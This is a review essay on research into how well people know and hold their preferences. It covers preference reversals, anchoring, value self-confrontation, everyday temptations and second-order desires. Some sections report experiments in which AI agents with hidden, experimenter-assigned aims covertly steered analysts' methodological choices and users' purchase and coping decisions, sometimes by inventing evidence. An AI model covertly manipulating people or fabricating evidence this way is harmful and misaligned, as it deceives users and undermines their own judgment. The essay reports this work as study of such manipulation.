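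In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) reports that people did much worse. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices may be too few to identify a person's top attribute, since Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed a large number of choices to measure individual weights accurately. Participants may also have ranked what they care about in food generally, and many people who sincerely care about fibre still choose crisps.

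That possibility matters for second-order preferences, because a person's stated ranking might describe the priorities they have or the ones they would like to have. An experimenter measuring self-knowledge would treat any difference between the two as an error. But a smoker who ranks health first and buys cigarettes may have made no error if they took the question to be about what they wish mattered most to them.

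Even good self-knowledge may not be precise enough to protect someone who is nearly undecided. In Morris and colleagues' studies, the weights people reported differed from the estimated weights by 0.12 to 0.21 on average. A writer whose actual weight on achievement is 0.5 may think it is 0.4, and in the earlier arithmetic that difference is enough to change the preference from writing to walking. The writer presumably still knows which they currently prefer, but not how small a change in weight would reverse that preference.

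People also can't easily tell whether they are accurate. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. The researchers found no personal trait that predicted accuracy.

The researchers in these studies did not try to change what participants cared about. Morris and colleagues suggest doing so as a further test. Other experiments have shown that subtle visual cues can alter how people weigh attributes, and researchers could check whether people notice the change and report it correctly. This would be more informative about manipulation than the studies so far, because a person might accurately report a weight of 0.4 without knowing that it was 0.5 an hour earlier.

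### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A trial from October 2026 comes closer to this, with an actual influencer whose aims the experimenters chose at random. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative and to recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

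The analysis required four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), one was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

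Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Even among participants who had already taken a side, the agent's lean raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. On the final recommendation, the agent's lean made a difference of 17 points, which could be due to chance. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, although an effect as large as the one on the four decisions is unlikely to depend on that.

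Afterwards, most participants accurately remembered what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

This trial concerns professional judgment. The analysts presumably wanted a sound analysis throughout, so the agent changed their beliefs about how to produce one rather than their priorities. An analyst who cares little whether to divide by hectares or by costs may also give way more easily than a writer would over their own ambitions.

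The 15% is also easy to misread, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally give the reasons for it and don't say who suggested them. An analyst who found the agent's argument convincing would be right to repeat it, and might have named the agent at once if asked where the idea came from. The researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. The more troubling result for self-knowledge is that so many felt the recommendation was mainly theirs after a coin had settled most of the steps that led to it, so feeling that a conclusion is one's own seems to be weak evidence that nobody steered it.

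### Wants, weights and where they came from

The experiments best support the claim that people often don't know where their preferences came from. The stocking experiment is the most direct evidence, since position affected which stockings people preferred and they denied that it had. The switched-photograph experiment shows how convincing a mistaken explanation can be to the person giving it. Neither experiment measures how often this happens in ordinary life, so the word "rarely" is still a guess.

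The evidence on weights mostly goes against Zard, at least for people who are attending to a short list of attributes. There is even less reason to think people usually don't know what they want. Zard's phrase was about how people *order* their desires, and it would have been much stronger as a remark about where those desires come from.

However, an influencer may sway even people who know their own priorities. The writer can know that they want to be outside and exactly how much they care about the draft, and still give the friend's suggestion as much weight as an idea of their own.

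Almost all of these experiments concern first-order preferences and the priorities behind them. Morris and colleagues asked participants which method of choosing a person *should* use, but left the answers out of their analysis. Even those answers would only be close to second-order preferences, because a view about the best way to pick a flat isn't a wish to have different priorities. A direct test would ask people how much weight they give each attribute and how much they would like to give it, then shift their actual weights and see whether their desired weights also changed.

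## Experiments on how easily priorities change

A person's priorities can change without anyone trying to change them. The writer may prioritize the draft when looking at the calendar, but the sun when looking out of the window. Psychologists have reversed people's preferences just by changing the form of the question, which is some of the best evidence that priorities are "fluid", as Zard puts it. But to show that others can exploit this, an experiment has to shift people's priorities in a direction chosen in advance.

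### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose you can play one of two bets. The safe bet gives you a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives you a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same:

Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Anyone with a single settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet they picked. But 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot every time they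 had picked the safe bet.

The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they picked. Those who picked the safe bet gave equally strong ratings whether or not they later contradicted themselves, so indifference doesn't explain the contradictions.

In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet instead. In a third, students played for real money on a roulette wheel. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving a final answer. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

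| Experiment | Participants | After picking the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | After picking the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary sales | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary purchases | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would have produced about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. In the second experiment, raising the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's made people more likely to price the long shot above the safe bet, but didn't affect which bet they picked. The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

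The options and the information stayed the same, so the reversals are evidence that people's priority ranking changed. People gave the prize more weight when pricing than when choosing, much as the writer gave achievement less weight after hearing about the warm grass, though nobody in the experiments had argued for the change.

Economists were sceptical, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) ran a series of experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals still occurred after Grether and Plott changed the method, although Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on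 average. Half a century after the first experiments, Li and Loomes described the effect as well replicated and the opposite reversal as relatively rare.

The word "fluid" doesn't fit such a regular result very well. In the first experiment, 70% of the students never priced the safe bet above the long shot, so their ranking by price was quite steady, though it differed from the ranking they used when choosing. This regularity is useful to someone who wants to sell long shots, because they know to ask people to name a price rather than choose between the bets.

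The third experiment also gives rare evidence of what people think of their own inconsistency. Afterwards, the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 participants and explained that their answers conflicted. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter described a money pump, in which they would buy the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they liked better, and sell that back for less. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they really felt. One participant admitted to judging the bets in two inconsistent ways, but thought both ways were good enough for betting.

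Most participants didn't stand by the reversal once they understood it. But the interviewer pressed harder on those who held out, so some may have given in to avoid conflict.

The students would probably have lost less to a real money pump than their selling prices suggest, because a dealer can't run a money pump on people who won't buy. Their selling prices averaged $3.56 more than the long shots were worth, but when they had to say what they would pay, the average was 4 cents less than the long shots were worth.

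Lichtenstein and Slovic decline to call the behaviour irrational, because rough methods of pricing save effort and may usually give good enough results, assuming the world isn't designed to exploit them. Zard is concerned with settings where somebody has designed the choice to exploit these methods.

### A bottle of wine and a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether a completely irrelevant number, and not just the form of the question, could change what people would pay. In one study it reports, postgraduate business students looked at products such as wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. They turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave their own valuations.

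*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later article by the same researchers, reports that students whose numbers were in the bottom fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, while those in the top fifth priced it at $27.91. The two groups should have valued the bottle about equally, because the digits have nothing to do with taste or knowledge of wine. Researchers call this kind of irrelevant number an anchor.

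These prices imply that, given a choice between the bottle and $20, the average student in the bottom fifth would take the money, while the average student in the top fifth would take the wine. The anchor didn't change anyone's options or give them relevant information, so it again most likely changed how they ranked their priorities.

Yet once the students had put a price on one thing, they priced others sensibly in relation to it, setting higher prices for better quality or larger quantities. The anchor raised or lowered all their prices but left the order of the goods mostly intact. This pattern makes an arbitrary influence hard to detect, because a person who pays more for better wine appears to know what wine is worth to them. It also means that the first number can keep affecting later valuations after the person has stopped thinking about it.

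The students' preferences may have been incomplete before the experiment, rather than fluid. A student who thought the bottle was worth somewhere between $8 and $28 had no definite preference between it and $20 until the anchor created one. Few people would defend paying three times as much for wine because of their social security number, but they might defend the price itself, since it was within the range they already thought reasonable.

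The original effect was unusually large. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to repeat it and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the value of lotteries, according to a passage quoted by the economist Jason Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that results are robust for classic anchoring tasks but inconsistent for what people will pay. *Anchoring in economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than the early studies had reported. So irrelevant numbers do seem to influence prices, but the original threefold difference is a poor estimate of the effect's size.

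### Values over years

People have little reason to decide in advance how much they would pay for a particular bottle of wine, but more reason to work out how much they care about freedom, security or achievement. Psychologists call these broad priorities values, and study how stable they are by giving the same people a questionnaire two or more times, often years apart.

*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* reviews findings that values are largely stable, and adds that when people enter a new situation, they tend to develop values that suit it better. A new parent, for example, might start to care more about security. Greater upheaval tends to go with greater change, but even then, if one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values usually do too, and opposed values become less important.

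This is hard to reconcile with "always fluid" if the phrase refers to a person's broadest priorities, but easier if it refers to how they rank their wants on a given afternoon. The writer might rate achievement just as highly every January for ten years and still give it less weight whenever the sun comes out. Two questionnaires a year apart would miss those changes. The usual statistics also don't rule out a slow drift, because they often compare people with one another. If everyone in a sample came to care a little less about achievement, the most ambitious people could still be the most ambitious, and the correlation between the two years would be high.

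Some of the stability may come from people's surroundings. Someone who values adventure is more likely to choose a job and friends that reward it, which gives them little reason to change. Their values might be less stable if someone else chose their surroundings.

Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire. They distinguish temporary changes, such as a response to an experiment, from long-term ones. Their definition assumes that people know what their values are. They also accept that people can act on a value without being conscious of it at the time, which resembles part of Zard's view. But a priority that is unconscious in this sense can still last for decades.

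Questionnaires about values may not measure the priority ranking in quite the same way that a choice between two bets does. Someone who rates the values that guide their life is likely to think about what they approve of as well as what they want. Their ratings could be closer to what Watson means by values, or even to a second-order preference. If so, the stability of these ratings is a hopeful sign for the ticket holder, who needed a steady second-order preference to settle which ticket to keep. But measuring the stability of second-order preferences directly would require asking people what they wish mattered to them, and asking again later.

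### Showing people a conflict in their own ranking

From the late 1960s, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change values by making people dissatisfied with the ones they had. In his method, called value self-confrontation, college students ranked 18 values and then saw how other students had ranked them, with freedom near the top and equality well below it.

According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), the experimenter also told the students that those who ranked freedom high and equality low valued freedom for themselves but not for others. The experimenter added that opponents of civil rights showed the greatest gap between the two values. A student who supported civil rights would presumably find this uncomfortable, and could relieve the discomfort by ranking equality higher.

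Rokeach reported that students who had been through this procedure still ranked equality higher more than a year later. They were also more likely than a control group to respond to a letter from the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, inviting them to join. This response matters because students might have changed a questionnaire answer only to please the experimenter, but they had no obvious reason to connect the letter with the experiment.

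Rokeach was measuring the priority ranking, one of the four targets of influence, but his procedure seems to depend on second-order preferences. A student who was content to care more about their own freedom than about other people's would have no reason to change. The discomfort comes from students discovering that their ranking isn't the one a person like them ought to have. This would explain why a one-hour session could have an effect that lasted a year. In the wine experiment, people had no second-order preference that supported the anchor's effect.

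The message is openly about the student's priorities, so it isn't covert, as Zard's definition of manipulation requires. It is less clear whether it is rational persuasion. The inference from the ranking is weak, because a student can put freedom first and mean freedom for everyone, and others may have ranked equality low because they took it to mean equal incomes. Telling such students that they resemble opponents of civil rights is closer to a guilt trip than to an argument. A student who later approved of the change might be glad to have noticed a real inconsistency or might just have accepted an accusation, and the new ranking would be the same in either case.

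*The Great American Values Test* (1984), by Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube, describes a field test of the method on television. In 1979, stations in one part of Washington State broadcast a half-hour programme that showed viewers how Americans ranked various values and challenged them about freedom, equality and "a world of beauty". Stations in a comparable city didn't show it. Over the following months, people who had watched without interruption gave more money than non-viewers to causes connected with these values, such as protecting the environment.

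The donations are better evidence of practical importance than a new ranking on a form, because the donors gave up money some weeks after the broadcast. They are weaker evidence about causes, because people chose whether to watch and whether to keep watching, and those who sat through half an hour on values may already have been more generous. A donation could also reflect a change in belief rather than priorities. A viewer might have cared about the environment all along and learned that it needed help.

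In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) studied a more personal goal. Their preliminary study found that people who had succeeded in losing weight valued "wisdom" more highly relative to "happiness" than people who had failed. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to value self-confrontation, a group discussion or no treatment. The self-confrontation group ranked their own values and learned how the values of successful and unsuccessful dieters differed. They lost more weight than the other groups over two months, and the loss lasted for a further year.

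These participants probably had the second-order preference already, since many people who are trying to lose weight would like food to matter less to them. The experimenters gave them a way to act on it. Sally's new values, by contrast, went against everything she had wanted to be. The study also suggests that it is easier to steer people towards a ranking they wish they had than away from one, although no group in the experiment received the opposite message. The argument behind the treatment is again incomplete, because people may come to value wisdom as a result of losing weight, in which case copying their values needn't help.

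Self-confrontation doesn't always work. *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality*, a Washington State University dissertation, used it and found a significant change in how one group rated power, along with a change on a broader dimension about concern for others. But other values didn't change to match, and neither did participants' overall orientation. If raising one value normally raises neighbouring values, an isolated change in a rating may be a change in how people answered one question. The dissertation concludes that the result challenges the usefulness of values as an explanation of behaviour, which seems a lot to infer from one unsuccessful treatment.

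### Advisers with a hidden aim

Rokeach told students what was supposedly wrong with their values, but Zard's claim that others can exploit people's priorities is mainly about concealed influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants, who each discussed three hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser.

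Half of the participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others considered emotional difficulties: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best for the person described. The worse purchases included a product that didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price and an expensive subscription. The worse ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection and blaming oneself.

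The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three advisers, all based on the language model GPT-4o. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked with their adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers instructed the neutral adviser to help the user. The second adviser had a hidden aim of earning points, with 100 if the user favoured a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and none for the best. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three received the participant's results on a short personality test.

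The first two columns of figures below give the share of decisions in which a participant's top-rated option changed for the worse or for the better. The last two come from comments participants wrote afterwards.

| Decisions and adviser | Changed for the worse | Changed for the better | Found the adviser helpful | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
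| Purchases: hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases: hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional: hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional: hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

The table uses the preprint's detailed results, which give somewhat different percentages for purchases than its abstract does. *PNAS* published a revised version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the revised version reports a shift towards worse options of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional decisions.

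Advisers with hidden aims had moderate to fairly large effects compared with the neutral adviser. Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, was between 0.64 and 0.68 for changes for the worse, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. The researchers compared ratings using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. It was between 0.34 and 0.68 for the option the adviser was promoting, and between 0.54 and 0.84 for the best option.

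Part of the difference arose because the neutral adviser had a good influence. In the emotional scenarios, people who talked to the neutral adviser raised their average rating of the best option from 7.22 to 8.25. People whose adviser had a hidden aim but no tactics lowered theirs only from 6.88 to 6.71. Their ratings of the option the adviser promoted rose substantially, from 5.75 to 7.19, so this adviser seems to have been better at making a bad option attractive than at putting people off the best one. The category "changed for the worse" also includes people who switched from one bad option to another.

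Giving the adviser the list of tactics made almost no difference to the proportion of changes for the worse. People whose adviser had the list mentioned an ulterior motive more often, at least for purchases. An influencer with a clear aim may not need special knowledge of psychology if the language model can find ways to persuade on its own.

Most participants with a manipulative adviser still described it as helpful. The researchers inferred this from open-ended answers, so they could have counted people who liked the conversation but didn't trust the advice. Even so, the table gives little reason to think people would have complained.

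### Beliefs or priorities

The ratings of options changed in the experiment, but a rating depends on beliefs as well as priorities. An adviser could raise a rating from 5 to 7 by persuading someone that a non-existent fitness tracker is real, which would change a belief, or that staying within the budget matters less than having more features, which would change their priority ranking.

The adviser given a list of tactics tried to change both what users believed and how much weight they gave to different considerations. Lichtenstein and Slovic held the information fixed, but this adviser made up evidence in 3.9% of its responses about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional difficulties. Far more often, in 29.8% and 45.8% of its responses, it tried to create pleasant associations with the promoted option. It also diverted attention from drawbacks, for example by suggesting that the user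 leave the price aside for now, which is a fairly direct way to reduce the weight they give it. But the same conversation could also have changed users' beliefs, and the adviser without the list was equally successful, so we can't tell from the frequency of each tactic which change mattered.

The results also may not reflect people's own priorities, because participants took the perspective of an imaginary user whose needs and budget the researchers had written. Someone who came to favour an expensive tracker may have stopped taking that user's budget seriously while remaining just as careful with their own. A stronger test would have participants shop for themselves and rate the importance of price, quality and other factors before and after the conversation.

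The second ratings came straight after the conversation, and the researchers didn't follow participants up later, so the change may have lasted minutes or months. They told everyone the real purpose of the study and which options were best, but didn't then ask for a third set of ratings, which could have shown more about what had changed. People who had only believed something false would probably have returned to the best option, while those who still favoured the promoted one might have had new priorities or might not have wanted to admit a mistake.

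One experiment on opinions gives some reason to doubt that disclosure would have undone the effect. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, in Neuroscience News, describes how more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking, some with an AI tool that suggested text favouring one side. The opinions of the tool's users moved towards that side without their noticing, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. They may have approved of their new opinions or failed to revise them. Putting the case in their own words may have made it feel like theirs, as with the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. However, the experiment measured opinions on public questions, which depend heavily on beliefs about facts.

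An influencer can also sometimes achieve a large result through several small ones. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that knowing which sides their AI agent happened to favour on four technical decisions was enough to predict 82% of the analysts' final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The analysts could have rejected the final advice and still reached the conclusion it favoured, because they had accepted the steps leading to that conclusion. These were professional judgments, but somebody could presumably steer a series of small personal choices similarly.

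Advice had no such effect on how much people gave to charity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real consequences after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots offered more facts and recommendations, but donations didn't differ between the three groups.

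People may have firmer views about their own money than about an imaginary person's fitness tracker. But Cheung studied ordinary advice from advisers with no hidden aim, and the average could have stayed the same because some people gave more and others gave less. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since a hidden aim can greatly change hypothetical ratings even if a convincing adviser without one leaves the average real donation unchanged. To find out whether a hidden aim also changes real donations, researchers would have to use Sabour and colleagues' advisers in Cheung's experiment.

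## Surveys and field studies of desires people wish they did not have

Experimenters can change how people rank their wants without asking how people would like to rank them. Some studies of everyday life come closer to that question by recording both what people want and whether they approve of wanting it. These studies can also give some idea of how often people have desires they disapprove of.

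### A week of beeps

For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave pocket computers to 208 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, and got usable data from 205. Most were students, and their average age was 25. The devices beeped seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants said whether they had a desire at that moment or had had one in the past half hour. If so, they reported what it was for, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how much it conflicted with their personal goals.

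Participants responded to more than 92% of the beeps and had a desire about half the time. They reported 7,827 desires, most commonly for food (28%), sleep (10%) and drink (9%).

Participants rated 53% of their desires as not conflicting with their goals at all, 27% as mildly or somewhat conflicting, and 20% as quite or highly conflicting. They tried to resist 42% of all their desires. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that people acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they did.

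People tried to resist about 7% of their desires but acted on them anyway (42% × 17%). These desires are the closest everyday equivalent to the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Each participant reported nearly three a week on average, and must have had many more that went unrecorded.

Strong desires were no more likely than weak ones to conflict with a goal. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, which analyses the same data by type of desire, reports that the strongest desires were for sleep and sex, while desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average. Cigarettes could still be hard to give up despite this low average, since a smoker who lights up at the first hint of a craving may rarely have a strong one to report.

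People don't always wish they didn't have a desire that conflicts with a goal. Someone who wants lunch at a bad moment may skip it without wishing for a smaller appetite. So the study doesn't show that people wish away nearly half of their desires. It may also miss some second-order desires, because it starts from what people already want and can't easily detect a wish to want something more than they do.

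Such wishes may be common. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* collected 41,461 reports and found a self-control conflict in 34% of them. About half of these conflicts involved getting started on something, most often studying. Another 27% involved keeping going, and only 21% involved resisting a temptation. Someone who can't start studying may have no particular desire they want to be rid of, and may just wish that studying appealed to them more.

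### Whose standards?

In Hofmann and colleagues' study, how much conflict people reported depended on their standards as well as their desires. Perfectionists reported more conflict than others. Participants who felt entitled to special treatment reported less, although 69 independent raters judged the kinds of desires they had to be, if anything, slightly more problematic. Women reported more conflict than men, although the raters judged women's desires less problematic.

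A low rate of conflict can also be a sign of success. People who scored well above average for self-control resisted 35% of their desires, compared with 42% for those well below average. The independent raters also judged the high scorers' desires to be less problematic. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that such people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. For example, a writer who works in a windowless room may have a strong second-order preference for putting work first and seldom have a conflict to report.

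Participants tried to resist 28% of their desires when somebody nearby or on a screen was already doing what they wanted to do, compared with 38% otherwise. But they didn't report less conflict between those desires and their goals. This fits the suspicion that people can be influenced to act against their goals without those goals changing. However, the study didn't assign participants to be around others, and a person who has already decided to have a drink may seek out people who are drinking.

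### Limits on tomorrow's phone use

People can tell a researcher that a desire conflicts with their goals without giving anything up. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studied whether people would go further and restrict themselves. About 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits on their future use of other apps.

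Nobody paid participants to set limits, but having the option reduced their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by an average of 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. People who were happy with how much they used their phones would have had little reason to restrict themselves. The length of the study also suggests that the wish to cut down was more than a passing mood.

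The researchers paid another randomly chosen group to use these apps less for three weeks. People in this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks afterwards. Allcott and colleagues conclude that social media use is habit-forming. They also fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

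If using an app less today makes a person want it less next month, a limit on use can change the desire as well as restrain it. A person who set a limit in order to want the app less would be acting on a second-order preference, like Jeffrey's smoker paying for treatment. But Allcott and colleagues also found evidence that people pay little attention to how their habits form. So most participants were probably trying to change what they did, and any change in what they wanted was a side effect.

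### Recommendations for the person one would like to be

In *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*, Khambatta and colleagues (2023) built systems that made personalised recommendations based on either what each person actually preferred or what they would ideally prefer. They compared the two approaches in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 participants.

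People who received recommendations based on their ideal preferences clicked on somewhat fewer of them. But they felt better off and were more likely to think they had spent their time well. They were also willing to pay more for the service, more inclined to use it again, and more convinced that the company cared about their interests.

This is good evidence that people can report ideal preferences that differ from their actual ones, and that the difference matters to them. If the ideal preferences had been random noise, recommendations based on them should have left people less satisfied. The experiment is weaker evidence about why people were satisfied. Someone who has just read something worthy may call it time well spent because they think they're supposed to. People also clicked less, presumably because they still found the other recommendations more tempting, so satisfying a second-order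 preference needn't change the first-order one.

### Three things a stated wish can mean

Suppose a writer says, "I wish I wanted to look at my phone less." This could express a real second-order preference, in which case the writer would rather not be tempted by the phone. The writer could also be repeating a social norm, since complaining about phones is now common. Or the writer might have two conflicting first-order desires, to watch videos tonight and to have a finished draft on Friday.

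None of the three studies completely separates second-order preferences from conflicts between now and later or from repeated norms. Hofmann and colleagues asked about goals, so their figures include many conflicts between now and later. Allcott and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss as repeated norms, because people who set limits gave up something they enjoyed, although they knew that researchers were recording their phone use. But the results can be explained without second-order preferences if people prefer on Monday to use their phones less on Tuesday, then prefer on Tuesday to use them more, since both preferences are about phones. Khambatta and colleagues come closest to measuring second-order preferences, but norms are most likely to influence people's answers when they are asked about an "ideal".

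The timing of the question matters too. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes collecting data on whether people identify with their preferences, and sketches two models. In one, people judge a choice after making it. In the other, the choice comes from a preference that they do or don't identify with. Judgments made afterwards are easier to collect, but people may adjust them to excuse what they have done. Hofmann and colleagues asked participants whether they had acted on a desire before asking how much it conflicted with their goals, so participants who had acted on it may have played down the conflict.

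A better test might offer people three remedies. The first would block the phone after an hour but leave the craving, the second would remove the craving, and the third would make phone use harmless, perhaps by adding an hour to the day for every hour spent on the phone. A person whose only problem was the unfinished draft should be happy with the third. Someone who still chose to lose the craving would seem to object to the desire itself.

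The third remedy is impossible, so researchers would have to ask people to imagine it. Even a person who chose to lose the craving might do so only because cravings are unpleasant. To find out how much norms affect the answers, researchers could ask some people in private and others in front of an audience. If far fewer people in the private group said they wanted to lose a desire, that would suggest that many of the public answers were meant to make a good impression.

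### Three versions of Sandra

These studies assume that it matters which desires people wish they had. Many philosophers go further and give such wishes some authority over what a person really wants. Joshua Knobe doubts that ordinary people do the same. His *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024) presents three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra.

In the first case, Sandra is addicted to heroin. She badly wants another hit and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her "true self", or who she is deep down. She is much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and philosophers usually explain this feeling by saying that she rejects the craving.

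In the second version, heroin disgusts Sandra, but her friends all use it, and she wishes she could lose her disgust and fit in. According to Knobe, people tend to say that the disgust is really hers, even though she rejects it. This suggests that people don't treat rejecting a desire as enough to put it outside the true self. He concludes that in both versions people ignored what Sandra rejected and assumed that her true self wanted what they thought was good, which was to avoid heroin.

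The third version is meant to remove this complication by giving readers no reason to think that either option is morally better. Sandra is a student who longs to study subject A but concludes, whenever she thinks about it, that she ought to study B. She stays up at night reading about A and wishes she could stop wanting to. Knobe says that most people then identify her true self with the unreflective desire to study A.

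Knobe also suggests why philosophers might have missed this. When people reject one of their own desires, it is usually a desire for something bad. Rejected desires therefore tend to seem foreign to the person, but the reason is that they are bad, not that the person rejects them.

The third version may be less neutral than it looks. Reading about a subject late at night is good evidence that someone loves it and might be happy studying it. The story doesn't say why Sandra thinks she should study B, so readers may imagine an anxious parent or a better salary. They could side with A because they think it would be better for her, which would again be favouring the good. Knobe gives no figures for this version, but it fits a finding mentioned in Strohminger, Knobe and Newman's review, *The True Self*, that people tend to see feelings as closer to the self than less emotional states of mind.

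### Loving fathers and deadbeat fathers

Knobe's argument draws on experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014). In the first, 130 people read about individuals who had changed for better or worse, such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one, or the reverse. Participants were more likely to say that a change came from the person's true self if it was an improvement. In the second, 201 people read about changes towards liberal or conservative views. They tended to attribute a change to the person's true self when it brought that person closer to the participants' own politics.

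The third experiment is the most relevant to second-order desires, because it concerned conflicts between feelings and beliefs. As Strohminger and colleagues summarise it, people assigned either the feeling or the belief to the true self depending on which they thought was good. For example, a conservative Christian man might be attracted to men but believe that homosexuality is a sin. Liberals tended to place the attraction in his true self, and conservatives didn't.

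Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans. Before collecting data, they registered their methods and had reviewers approve the plan. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed that each change reflected the person's true self.

| Change | Who rated it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Morally good | Everyone | 6.81 |
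| Morally bad | Everyone | 5.23 |
| Neutral | Everyone | 5.74 |
| Towards liberal views | Liberals | 6.11 |
| Towards liberal views | Conservatives | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative views | Liberals | 4.89 |
| Towards conservative views | Conservatives | 6.63 |

Both original findings replicated, but the effect of good and bad changes was smaller than in the original and the effect of politics was much larger. Lee and Feldman measured effects by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 for no effect to 1. For politics, it was 0.35, compared with 0.04 in the original.

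The tendency has exceptions. When participants had to choose between the true self and the "surface self", 233 attributed a boss's change for the worse to the true self, while 180 in a group of about the same size attributed a change for the better to it. The wording of the question may have influenced the answers, because it defined the surface self as what a person has learned from society or other people. Anyone who thinks good behaviour is mostly learned would have had trouble answering.

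### What the intuitions can settle

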